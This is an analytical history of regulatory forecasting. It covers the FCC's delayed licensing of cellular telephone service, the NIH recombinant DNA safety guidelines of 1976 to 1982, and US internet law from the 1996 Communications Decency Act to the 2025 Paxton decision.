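In the order, the FCC also predicted that a cellular system would cost so much, and need so many frequencies, that no city could support two of them, so it allowed only telephone companies to apply. The White House office had advised the opposite nine months earlier. It saw no strong signs of a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several, and it warned against committing to a single technology. The FCC eventually licensed two operators in each area. By 1996, the telephone company had fewer subscribers than its competitor in many cities.

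### Eight years of argument over licences

After 1974 the parties argued mainly about who should run the service. In March 1975 the FCC let other common carriers (companies that offer communications to the general public) apply for the single licence in each area. AT&T's small rivals in mobile telephony still expected it to win every licence because it owned the technology, and they went to court but lost in 1976. In July 1975 AT&T had applied to run a trial in Chicago. The small rivals and Motorola, which sold them their radios, opposed it. The FCC took until March 1977 to approve the trial, which began serving 2,000 customers in January 1979.

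In 1979 AT&T proposed a compromise to Congress in which each area would have one system run by the telephone company and one run by a rival. The FCC accepted the idea of two operators in 1981 and completed the rules in March 1982, giving each operator 20 MHz. AT&T, which had a stake in the outcome, estimated that shrinking each system from 64 to 20 MHz would raise the cost per user from about $650 to $1,600, not counting the telephone itself.

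The FCC then asked every applicant for a detailed engineering plan and intended to choose among the applicants at hearings. According to the trade paper RCR Wireless, the applications included forecasts of demand. The FCC received 194 applications for the 30 largest markets and 396 for the next 30. It switched to lotteries for the smaller markets, and more than 90,000 applicants entered for markets 91 to 305.

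These delays did not depend on a new forecast of subscriber numbers, but they make sense only if the public loses little from each year without the service. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, found no sign that the FCC had ever considered that loss.

The FCC therefore took 35 years to correct its mistake, from its refusal in 1947 to its rules in 1982. It changed its mind in 1968 because of the empty television channels and the new technology. Hausman thinks the FCC would have taken even longer after 1968 if other countries had not already started cellular services.

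### What the industry expected

The best-known forecast from this period was that 900,000 Americans would have cellular telephones in 2000. The actual number was more than 109 million, about 120 times as many. Reason says that AT&T commissioned the forecast from the consultants McKinsey in 1980, but cites no report. Sisodia, a business professor writing in the mid-1990s, attributes the same number to Bell Laboratories. Hausman writes that AT&T predicted about 1 million subscribers in 1999, and he dates the prediction to the company's break-up in the early 1980s. AT&T evidently expected about a million subscribers, but McKinsey's role is uncertain.

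Other companies' forecasts were only a little bolder. Early in 1984, Donald Porter, marketing director of Telephone and Data Systems, predicted more than 2 million American subscribers by the end of the century. RCR Wireless reports that this seemed boastful at the time.

The industry used the results of AT&T's Chicago trial to estimate the potential market at 2 per cent of the population, or about 4.5 million people at the time. This was five times the famous forecast but still far too low, since 16 per cent of Americans had a cellular telephone by the end of 1996. By delaying the trial, the FCC had also delayed the best evidence about demand. Waiting could do little to improve the decision, because nobody could learn much until customers had tried the service.

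AT&T acted on its low expectations for cellular telephones. The settlement that broke up the company did not mention them, a former government lawyer told RCR Wireless. When a reporter asked at the press conference who would get the cellular business, AT&T's executives conferred and gave it to the local telephone companies that were about to split from AT&T.

The FCC can fairly say in its defence that the companies forecast no better. But a regulator's low forecast does more damage than a company's because it can keep everyone out of the market, as the FCC's did. When AT&T forecast too low, it lost a business that companies with more faith in it could take up. McCaw, for example, bid for licences in several large cities when few others were trying.

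### Hausman's estimate of the cost

Hausman, an economist who had given evidence for telephone companies in an FCC case, estimated that cellular service was worth about $50 billion a year to American consumers and that the delay had cost close to $100 billion in total.

1. Estimate the demand curve, which gives the number of subscribers at each price. Hausman used prices and subscriber numbers from the 30 largest metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993, and allowed for differences in income, population and commuting time. Strong demand can itself push up the local price, so he relied on the part of each city's price that he could predict from outside influences, such as prices in other cities. He found an elasticity of 0.51, meaning that a price 10 per cent higher reduces the number of subscribers by about 5 per cent.
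2. Find the price at which demand falls to zero, which economists call the virtual price. People who cannot buy a service at all are in the same position as people who face this price.
3. Calculate the consumer surplus, the difference between the most that customers would have paid and what they did pay. On a graph it is the area below the demand curve and above the actual price. If the curve is a straight line, the area is a triangle, equal to half the number of subscribers multiplied by the gap between the virtual price and the actual one.

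When the elasticity is the same at every price and greater than 1, and changes in income do not matter, the surplus has a simple formula:

surplus = spending ÷ (elasticity − 1)

Hausman's other example was voice mail, which the FCC had held back under its rules for separating computer services from the telephone network. He estimated its elasticity at 1.61. If customers spent a hypothetical $100 million a year on voice mail, their surplus would be 100 ÷ 0.61, or about $164 million. With a straight demand line through the same point, the surplus is spending divided by twice the elasticity, which is 100 ÷ 3.22, or about $31 million, so the assumed shape of the curve alone changes the result about fivefold.

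The simple formula does not work for cellular telephones, because their price elasticity of demand is below 1. When a price rise of 10 per cent loses only 5 per cent of customers, total spending goes up, and the area under the demand curve grows without limit as the price rises. Hausman therefore measured the area only back to the market's position in 1985, and got $49.8 billion a year. The standard error was $22.6 billion, so the data are compatible with anything from about $5 billion to $94 billion. With a straight-line demand curve instead, he got $24.2 billion.

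Hausman then raised the lower estimate to $31 billion. He argued that the straight line implied a virtual price (the price at which demand falls to zero) of only $97 a month, although some customers were already paying as much as $125. This adjustment seems to be a mistake. With an average bill of $48.84 and an elasticity of 0.51, the virtual price is about $145, and $97 is roughly the difference between that price and the average bill. The original $24 billion is therefore the better lower estimate.

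Hausman estimated the cost of delay by imagining that Americans in 1983 had already had cellular service for ten years. He started from demand in 1994 and assumed a price 50 per cent higher. This gave a loss of $33.5 billion for 1983 alone, in 1994 dollars. When he also halved demand, because early telephones would have been less useful, the loss was $16.7 billion. He does not show how he reached his total of $100 billion. Ten years at even the lower figure would come to $167 billion, so he presumably assumed smaller losses in the earlier years. A 1991 study by Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley had put the cost of a ten-year delay at $85 billion.

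The losses are so large because customers lose the whole surplus from a service they can't buy, but only part of it from one that is badly priced. Hausman and Sidak (2014), in *Telecommunications Regulation*, call the harm from holding back new services a first-order loss and the harm from distorted prices a second-order loss.

### Two published objections

In a comment printed with Hausman's paper, the economist Ariel Pakes accepted the lower estimate of the yearly gain because he could easily believe that the keenest business customer would pay more than $100 a month. He did not accept the statistics behind the estimate, because any such calculation needs the demand curve at prices nobody has observed and so depends heavily on assumptions. He also objected that Hausman had left out competing products, such as older car telephones, and had not asked whether the delay brought any benefits.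 He added that a full account should include companies' lost profits, which would raise the estimated cost of the delay.

Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, criticised the comparison with a hypothetical 1983. He noted that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so an early service would have cost well over 50 per cent more. Hausman spreads the cost of a telephone over three years, which adds $72 a month for a $2,600 handset. Adding service at 50 per cent above the later average bill brings the total to about $145, roughly the price at which the straight demand line falls to zero customers. On the constant-elasticity curve, more than half of customers would still subscribe at that price. Customers did buy at such prices, but slowly. The country took nearly four years to reach 1 million subscribers, according to RCR Wireless, and had more than 13 million after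 ten.

Rosston also pointed out that under the decisions of 1974 and 1975, an earlier service would have been a monopoly. The long argument at least produced two competitors. A 1992 FCC study, described in *Estimating the Costs of Telecommunications Regulation* (Huber, Mathew and Thorne, 1997), suggests how much competition can matter. It estimated the effects of moving one UHF television channel in Los Angeles to cellular service. Closing the station would cost viewers and its owner $139 million over nine years. Giving the frequencies to the two existing cellular companies would bring a gain of only $118 million if prices stayed the same. If a third company used them and prices fell by a quarter, the net gain would be $783 million. Rosston was defending his employer, but his objection has merit, because Hausman's estimate leaves out the higher prices that a monopoly might have charged.

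### How early the equipment could have been ready

Hausman assumed that the technology was ready in the early 1970s, and the 1991 study concluded that service could have begun in 1973. Engel's recollections make that date doubtful. When he and his colleagues were designing the system in the late 1960s, each telephone would need a microprocessor, and the first simple ones were still in the laboratory. Mobile radios of the time needed a separate crystal, in a small heated container, to hold the frequency of each channel, so a set with 800 channels was not feasible. The digital circuits that could replace those crystals were also experimental. Some people at Bell Laboratories doubted that the system would work at all.

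The Chicago trial is a better guide to when cellular service could have begun than the call that Martin Cooper, a Motorola executive, made from a handheld cellular telephone in 1973, because a service needs a network as well as a working handset. AT&T took 22 months to get from the FCC's approval to its first trial customers, so prompt approval in 1975 would have allowed a trial in 1977 and perhaps a commercial service a year or two later. Japan opened its first cellular network in December 1979, and the Nordic countries followed in 1981. These dates suggest that the FCC delayed the service by roughly four to seven years, while Hausman put the delay at seven to ten.

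Cellular telephones depended on microprocessors and computer-controlled switches that did not exist in 1947, so the refusal that year cannot have delayed them by the four decades that Reason claims in its headline. The refusal did keep ordinary mobile telephones scarce for a generation. It may also have slowed work on cellular systems, since AT&T had little reason to develop a system for which it had no frequencies.

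The cost of a four-year delay depends on why subscriptions grew. If they grew because electronics became cheaper, a start in 1979 would only have added four early years with fewer than a million users. Hausman's lower estimate of the value of cellular service works out at about $580 a year per subscriber, so the loss would be around $1 billion. If subscriptions grew because people got used to the idea and networks spread in the years after launch, an earlier start would also have brought forward the boom of the 1990s, and the loss would be tens of billions of dollars. Both surely played a part, so the cost of the delay is much less certain than the value of the service.

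## Recombinant DNA: the safety rules of 1974 to the early 1980s

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued rules for genetic engineering in June 1976 to guard against a kind of outbreak that nobody had seen. The rules called for a review at least once a year, and the NIH loosened them after two and a half years, whereas the FCC took 35 years to reverse its judgment on mobile telephones.

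Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes a typical experiment. Some bacteria carry a few of their genes on small loops of DNA called plasmids. A researcher extracts a plasmid, cuts it open with an enzyme and mixes it with DNA cut in the same way from another species, such as a frog. Some of the loops close with a piece of the other species' DNA inside. The researcher puts these loops back into bacteria, and each time a bacterium divides, both daughter cells get a copy. The added DNA is usually one gene or less, and the cell already has thousands.

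### The gut bacterium

Most researchers used *Escherichia coli* as the host. Biologists knew it better than any other bacterium, but many strains live in the human intestine and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, learned that Paul Berg's group at Stanford was considering combining bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He telephoned Berg to object to putting such genes into "a bug that grows in your gut" (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*), and Berg held off on the experiment.

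An outbreak could start only if several things happened in turn. The altered bacterium had to leave the laboratory, most likely inside a worker. It had to survive in the gut, or pass its plasmid to another bacterium that could. The foreign gene had to work there and do harm, and the bacteria carrying it had to spread from person to person.

In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The eleven signatories said that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause might prevent some worthwhile research from ever happening. Nobody could enforce the pause, but everyone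 observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### The Asilomar conference

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. They included 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead, with precautions in proportion to the estimated risk of each experiment. It recommended postponing a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

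The organisers openly treated their estimates as guesses. They recognised that many of the hazards might prove smaller or less likely than they suspected, and they wanted protection to be "greater at the beginning" and to change as evidence arrived. They also listed what they did not know, such as how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory. They added that molecular biologists did not generally do that kind of research and so would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

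### What the 1976 guidelines required

An NIH advisory committee (the RAC) first met right after Asilomar and spent over a year drafting guidelines. Most critics who wrote in about one draft thought it was too lax. NIH (1976) announced the final guidelines on 23 June and said they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

In *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, Singer (1977) explains how the guidelines worked. Every permitted experiment needed two kinds of barrier. One was physical containment, which had four levels. P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory. P2 laboratories also limited access and used safety cabinets for work that might spray droplets. In a P3 laboratory, lower air pressure made air flow inwards from the corridor. P4 laboratories were sealed units where people worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets and showered before leaving.

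Biological containment meant using microbes that could hardly live outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, relied on *E. coli* K-12, a strain that had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and did not usually settle in a healthy bowel. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or the plasmid further, for example by making the bacterium depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They then had to show in the laboratory that no more than about one in 100 million bacteria would preserve the foreign DNA outside special conditions. EK3 systems had to pass tests in animals as well. A failure of physical containment, such as a leaking air filter, would not help the bacterium survive outside, so a single accident was unlikely to defeat both the physical and biological barriers.

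The required levels rose with the estimated danger of the foreign DNA. For "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers cut up all of an organism's DNA and inserted the unsorted pieces into *E. coli*, the main requirements were these:

| Source of the foreign DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
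| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P4 (or P3) | EK2 (or EK3 with P3) |

Primate DNA ranked highest because its genes were the most likely to work in people, and because it might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the few P4 laboratories could do these experiments. A researcher who had purified a fragment to 99 per cent and shown that it contained no harmful genes could drop one level on either the P or the EK scale.

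NIH banned six kinds of experiment for the time being:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease agents or from certain cancer viruses
- deliberately cloning genes for powerful toxins, such as botulinum toxin
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving microbes drug resistance that they were not known to acquire naturally, if this could undermine treatment
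- growing more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless the RAC made an exception.

The scientist in charge had to assess the hazard and train the staff. A biohazard committee at the university certified the laboratory, and the scientists who reviewed grant applications for NIH checked the assessment. Anyone who broke the rules could lose their funding, but NIH had no further power because the first version of the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for their own grants, but private companies could ignore them.

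### The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in a densely populated city, and some of its own biologists objected. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025), a history written for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, Mayor Alfred Vellucci read about the plan in a local newspaper in June 1976. Vellucci, who had often fought the university over land and parking, called a public hearing, which took place on the evening of the day NIH released its guidelines. The scientists at Asilomar had treated safety as something for scientists to manage inside the laboratory, but Vellucci asked about the sewers and why the neighbours had no say.

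The city council suspended the research while a review board studied it. Talbot says the suspension lasted six months and covered only P3 and P4 work, while Scheffler describes a three-month halt to all recombinant DNA research. The board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and by Talbot's account none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with additions that included health monitoring for laboratory workers. The council adopted the report in February, banned P4 work and set up a city biohazards committee.

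People with no scientific stake in the research had thus looked at the evidence for months and reached nearly the same answer as NIH. In 1978 the city accidentally repealed its rules while passing another ordinance, and the mistake came to light only in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory.

### Loosening the rules

In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risk of *E. coli* K-12. They agreed it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. By that autumn Berg himself no longer believed the research could spread dangerous new organisms, and he opposed a bill in Congress to regulate it.

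NIH proposed looser rules in September 1977, held further meetings on viruses and plant diseases, and published a second proposal that filled 136 pages of the Federal Register. Its December 1978 revision lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. It also let anyone propose a change. NIH would publish the proposal for comment at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the committee would vote in public, and an NIH official would decide. The first revision had taken 30 months, but NIH then made thirteen more sets of changes by August 1982, about one every three months.

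Some of the evidence came from experiments that NIH funded to test the risks. In September 1979 NIH adopted a formal plan for assessing those risks, which it later updated. That month the RAC also voted for a broad exemption for work with K-12. At least one scientist objected that the test results were not yet clear enough to justify the exemption and that the work was moving too fast.

The guidelines required NIH to set containment "high initially" and lower it only on substantial evidence, which put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to relax the rules. With leaded petrol, the burden had fallen on those who wanted the lead removed. Biologists also had a strong reason to do the safety research because they wanted looser rules, whereas the lead companies could only lose by such research. But nearly all of NIH's revisions loosened the rules, and nobody knows whether it could have tightened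 them as quickly if an experiment had gone badly.

### Low risk or good precautions?

Talbot writes that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones over more than ten years, and nobody had demonstrated any actual hazard. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. By the rule used earlier for leaded petrol, after a million harmless clones the true rate could still be three dangerous ones per million, and a single organism that could spread by itself might be enough to cause serious harm. Researchers had also made many of the clones under containment, and the guidelines had barred the experiments that looked most dangerous.

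The relaxation of the rules provides a better test. If containment had been preventing disease, cases should have appeared as laboratories gave it up and companies moved from ten-litre cultures to far larger ones, but none did. Containment also sometimes failed. In June 1982 a technician at Biogen's Cambridge laboratory poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president had to take samples from the sewers. Scheffler mentions no illness from the spill.

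There were also biological reasons to expect little harm, some of them known in 1976. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) noted that a foreign gene would usually slow a bacterium's growth. It gave the example of a new strain that made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival. After 207 generations, or under nine days at one generation an hour, the new strain would make up only one in a million of the population. A gene for drug resistance could reverse that result by helping its carrier survive, so the ban on spreading such genes was well founded.

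In 1976 NIH was also somewhat reassured because no one had yet shown that bacteria could accurately express the genes of complex organisms. Within a few years bacteria were making human insulin, so that reassurance no longer applied. The case for safety then depended mainly on the weakness of the K-12 strain, but it still held up.

The risk from ordinary experiments with K-12 was therefore low, and the alarm about them was false. The same evidence does not show that the banned experiments, such as cloning the genes for botulinum toxin, were safe, because almost nobody had tried them. It is also of little use for judging the risk from hosts that thrive outside the laboratory.

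Caution was reasonable in 1975, given what scientists knew then. Fredrickson, who was NIH's director when it issued the guidelines, writes that many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling disease organisms or in how microbes live in nature. They also had the troubling precedent of SV40, which had contaminated early polio vaccine and so entered millions of people. Singer noted in 1977 that the virus had caused these people no known harm, but tumours can take decades to appear. No meeting like Falmouth had yet taken place, though one held two years earlier than Falmouth might have removed much of the worry about K-12.

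### What people expected, and the industry that followed

Early forecasts of the technique's importance were unusually good. The Asilomar organisers admitted that it had no practical use yet but saw "every reason to believe" that it would have one. In its 1976 statement, NIH named human insulin, growth hormone and the clotting factor that haemophiliacs lack as likely products, though it called all such applications speculative. By 1983 bacteria had produced human insulin, growth hormone and interferon, and NIH had approved plans to manufacture them on a large scale. Other hopes were premature. NIH had also mentioned crops that make their own nitrogen fertiliser, which Talbot still described as a future goal in 1983.

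The rules fitted this forecast badly. They governed academic research, but companies soon accounted for 95 per cent or more of the technique's use, according to Scheffler. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some of which would have covered industry, but neither house voted on any of them. In 1980 NIH invited companies to comply voluntarily, and 51 had registered their safety committees by 1983.

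### A cheap false alarm

On one reading of these events, the scientists overestimated the danger but did little damage, because the rules were easy to revise. The original pause lasted about seven months. Afterwards, some researchers lost more time than others. Harvard biologists had to borrow space at MIT or further away until their laboratory was ready, and the chemist Walter Gilbert took important gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory to avoid delays in Cambridge. Fredrickson also counts half a decade of quarrels between scientists and the public as a harm. These delays and quarrels were modest compared with even a small chance of a new epidemic.

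The mistake in the early rules could have done much more harm. NIH could change its guidelines without a new law because they were conditions on its grants. A federal statute would have been harder to amend every three months, so the failure of the bills in Congress helped to limit the harm.

Scheffler goes further and argues that local rules helped the biotechnology industry. Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980 partly because "the battle [...] has been fought" there, while the response of neighbouring towns was still unpredictable. Biogen helped the city write a new ordinance, accepted inspections and fees, and objected only to a full annual review of its permit, which might have stranded an investment of millions of dollars. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried to settle in Somerville, which had no rules. Some 200 residents came to discuss the plan, the aldermen would not grant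 a permit, and the company eventually moved to Cambridge. The Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and ninety of its communities had rules on recombinant DNA by 2024.

This is good evidence that firms can prefer a strict rule to an unpredictable one, but much weaker evidence that the rules caused the growth. Biogen's advisers insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, and those universities would have drawn companies anyway. In California, Genentech and Cetus picked towns where they expected less regulation, and they also prospered.

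### What the safety debate left out

Critics argue that scientists used Asilomar to keep control by reducing a large public question to one of laboratory technique. The left-wing group Science for the People told participants in an open letter that such decisions needed public involvement. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue in *We've Been Here Before* that self-policing by experts never earns enough public trust, and that the Cambridge hearings did more to build that trust than the conference did.

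Several of the anniversary histories discuss who and what was missing from the Asilomar conference. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and would have brought an understanding of that threat. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the international treaty banning such weapons took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. NIH's 1976 statement had only one paragraph on deliberate misuse, which called the subject hypothetical and quoted a government lawyer's opinion that the treaty covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. In those years the Soviet Union, which had joined the treaty, was secretly trying to engineer more dangerous bacteria. The conference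 did not examine deliberate misuse, the more serious danger, though a broader agenda would hardly have stopped the Soviet work.

Many members of the public were worried about human genetic engineering. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025), a history of the German and American debates, finds that people had been arguing about it since the 1960s and often saw the new technique as its arrival. NIH said that altering human heredity raised serious moral questions and left them for other forums. On commerce, the Asilomar statement warned only that large-scale use might cause serious problems in the longer term. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the tension between safety and commercial promise back to the first cloning experiments, before the conference met.

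The charge that scientists narrowed the agenda to protect themselves is only partly fair. The Cambridge review board, whose members had no research to protect, also decided that the "philosophical issues" were outside its task. The narrow agenda is also a large part of why the rules could follow the evidence. Researchers could test within a year or two whether K-12 survives in the gut, but no experiment could have shown whether a government would build weapons or whether parents should be allowed to alter their children's genes.

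## The internet in American law: 1996 to 2025

NIH started with strict rules for recombinant DNA and loosened them as evidence arrived. American officials mostly took the opposite approach to the internet, leaving it largely alone because they expected it to become important. The main exception was a ban on indecent material that Congress passed in February 1996. The Supreme Court struck most of it down sixteen months later.

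### Data processing over telephone lines

Regulators' restraint began long before the web. In 1966 the FCC opened an inquiry into computers that customers used over telephone lines. It had to decide whether to regulate companies selling this service as telephone companies, whose prices it controlled. In 1971 it chose to leave data processing unregulated because many firms were competing to sell it, but it let large telephone companies enter the business only through separate subsidiaries.

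A second inquiry, which ended in 1980, produced a simpler rule. The FCC would regulate "basic" services, which carried a customer's information unchanged, but not "enhanced" services, which covered anything that a computer added. The internet providers of the 1990s counted as enhanced services. A 1983 exemption also spared them the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid to local networks, so many Americans could stay online for the price of a local call.

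The FCC assumed that computer services would grow, that competition would keep their prices down, and that the main danger came from the telephone monopoly. All three assumptions held up well. But the policy also delayed voice mail, and Hausman tried to estimate the cost of that delay.

### The two halves of the 1996 law

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was mainly about local telephone service, cable and broadcasting, and Congress spent the least time on the internet, which turned out to matter most. It held long hearings on six of the act's seven titles. The remaining title, the Communications Decency Act, dealt with the internet, and members added its provisions after the hearings had ended or during floor debate. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997) quotes Senator Patrick Leahy's complaint that the Senate "went in willy-nilly" after an hour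 or so of discussion.

The indecency ban made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to send an indecent message to someone the sender knew was under 18. Displaying "patently offensive" sexual or excretory material where a minor could see it was also a crime. Publishers had a defence if they checked ages, for example by credit card, or took other effective steps to keep children out. Congress assumed that the material seriously harmed children and that publishers could tell children from adults at an affordable cost.

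Some members of the House thought parents could already "child-proof the family computer" with commercial software. They proposed a substitute for the criminal ban, but Congress enacted both, and the substitute became Section 230. The same law therefore contained two conflicting forecasts: that children needed the protection of criminal law, and that private tools would be enough.

Section 230 also removed a legal incentive for online services not to moderate what people posted. Courts could hold a newspaper responsible for a libel in a reader's letter, but a bookseller was usually liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what a book contained. In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe like a bookseller because it did not review what people posted. In 1995 a New York court treated its rival Prodigy like a newspaper because it screened messages to keep its forums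 decent.

Congress removed that incentive by forbidding courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of what others post. It separately protected services that remove objectionable material in good faith, and it left federal criminal law and intellectual property law in force. Congress wrote in the statute that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation", and it evidently expected services to police themselves once doing so was legally safe.

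### The White House framework

On 1 July 1997, five days after the Court struck down the indecency ban, the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. This policy statement bound nobody outside the government. President Clinton's advisers wrote that the private sector should lead, and that where government had to act, its rules should be "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple".

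"A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce", which the White House published in 1997, forecast that internet commerce could reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. The Census Bureau later put American online retail sales in 2000 at about $28 billion. By 2024, those sales were about $1.2 trillion.

The framework predicted that companies could handle most problems themselves, including privacy. It acknowledged that pressure for government action would grow if industry failed to protect people's data, but it set no date for judging this and no test of failure. Congress passed a law on children's data in 1998 but still had no general privacy law in 2025. In 2024 it acted against a single foreign-owned company, TikTok, for collecting data on a large scale, although the U.S. Supreme Court noted that collecting and analysing data was by then "a common practice".

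### How *Reno* described the internet

Two groups of plaintiffs, 47 in all, challenged the indecency ban. They included the American Civil Liberties Union, Microsoft and a group that campaigned against prison rape. The trial court made 410 findings of fact, 356 of them from a statement both sides had agreed to. The Supreme Court therefore had a much fuller account of how people used the internet than it had for film in 1915.

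The trial court found that the number of host computers had grown from about 300 in 1981 to 9.4 million in 1996. About 40 million people used the internet by then, and the government expected 200 million by 1999, which implies growth of about 70 per cent a year. This was a good forecast, as estimates of the number of users in 1999 range from about 200 million to 280 million.

The court found that users seldom came across sexual material by accident. They had to type an address or follow a link, and almost all sexual images came after a warning. Software for parents could block known sites and certain words but could not yet recognise pictures. The court still expected that a "reasonably effective" way for parents to block such material would soon be widely available.

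It also found that the ban's defence was of little use to most publishers. No one could reliably check the age of someone in a chat room or on a mailing list. A website could ask for a credit card, but card companies would verify a card only as part of a sale or through a paid agency, and many non-commercial sites would have had to close. Congress's assumption about age checks was already wrong when it passed the law, and a hearing would probably have revealed this.

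The government wanted the Court to treat the internet like broadcasting, where it had allowed limits on indecency. The Supreme Court gave three reasons for refusing:

- Congress had supervised broadcasters from early on, but nobody had supervised the internet in that way.
- Broadcasters shared a small number of frequencies. The internet offered "relatively unlimited, low-cost capacity", so anyone with a telephone line could become a town crier.
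- A radio listener might hear something indecent without warning, while an internet user had to take a series of deliberate steps.

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the Court that its cases gave no reason to protect speech on the internet less than speech in print. The government had also argued that the ban would help the internet grow, because indecent material was driving people away. Stevens found this "singularly unpersuasive", since the internet was already growing dramatically without the ban.

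Of the three reasons, the one about deliberate steps has held up worst. David Finkelhor and colleagues surveyed 1,501 Americans aged 10 to 17 in 1999 and 2000, and a quarter had seen unwanted sexual pictures online in the past year. Later services removed many of the steps. A TikTok user opens the app to a feed of videos chosen by software, which is more like turning on a television than looking something up in a library.

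Justice Sandra Day O'Connor made a better long-range forecast in a separate opinion. She expected that publishers would one day be able to keep children out of adult areas online, as a shop can. But she agreed that the Court had to judge most of the ban by the technology of 1997.

### From *Ashcroft* to *Paxton*

Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, which covered only commercial websites and a narrower range of sexual material. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to keep the law from taking effect. The majority applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, the majority accepted findings that filters were less burdensome than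 age checks and might work better. Those findings were by then more than five years old, so the Court sent the case back for the trial judge to update them. The government never managed to enforce the law.

In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Court struck down a state law that barred registered sex offenders from social networks. Justice Anthony Kennedy described the internet, and social media in particular, as the most important place for people to exchange views. Twenty years after *Reno*, the justices considered the internet even more important and were still inclined to protect it.

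The Supreme Court changed course in 2025, when six justices upheld a Texas age-verification law in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. The law, passed in 2023, required commercial websites to check that visitors were adults if more than a third of a site's content was sexual material harmful to minors. A site that failed to do so faced penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if minors saw the material. At least 21 other states had similar laws. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important aim without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

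Justice Clarence Thomas, who had joined the majority in 2004, wrote the opinion and described the facts behind the two earlier decisions as obsolete. Quoting a 2002 guidebook, he called the internet of those years "still more of a prototype than a finished product". In 1999 two in five American households had internet access, mostly through a slow dial-up connection. In 2024, 95 per cent of teenagers had access to a smartphone. The website Pornhub published 1.36 million hours of new video in 2019, which would take more than 150 years to watch. Thomas wrote that the earlier Court "could not have conceived of these developments".

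The justices who decided *Reno* in 1997 had the evidence to imagine a much larger internet full of video, so it is too generous to excuse them for not foreseeing it. The findings in the case included a prediction that the number of users would grow fivefold within three years, and evidence that most online services could already carry moving pictures. In the guidebook Justice Thomas cited, Bill Gates and Al Gore were described as talking rapturously about video on demand. The justices had much less reason to foresee that nearly every teenager would have the internet on a phone.

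The justices disagreed much more about the law than about how the internet had changed. Thomas argued mainly that the earlier laws had banned material for adults as well as children, while Texas only asked adults to prove their age. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, rejected this distinction and counted four earlier cases in which the Court had applied strict scrutiny to similar laws (the textbook chapter *Unprotected Categories* reprints most of her dissent). But she accepted that a state could reasonably think the need to protect children had become more urgent, and that filters might not work as well as age checks. She thought Texas might win even under strict scrutiny.

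EFF, a digital-rights group, objects that the same growth increased the burden on adults, since an age check now affects far more people and lawful speech than it would have in the 1990s. The objection is sound, and Thomas's figures don't account for that burden. Kagan cited a finding that verification cost websites at least $40,000 for every 100,000 checks. She also raised the risk that someone would leak or sell a list of visitors, which is harder to quantify.

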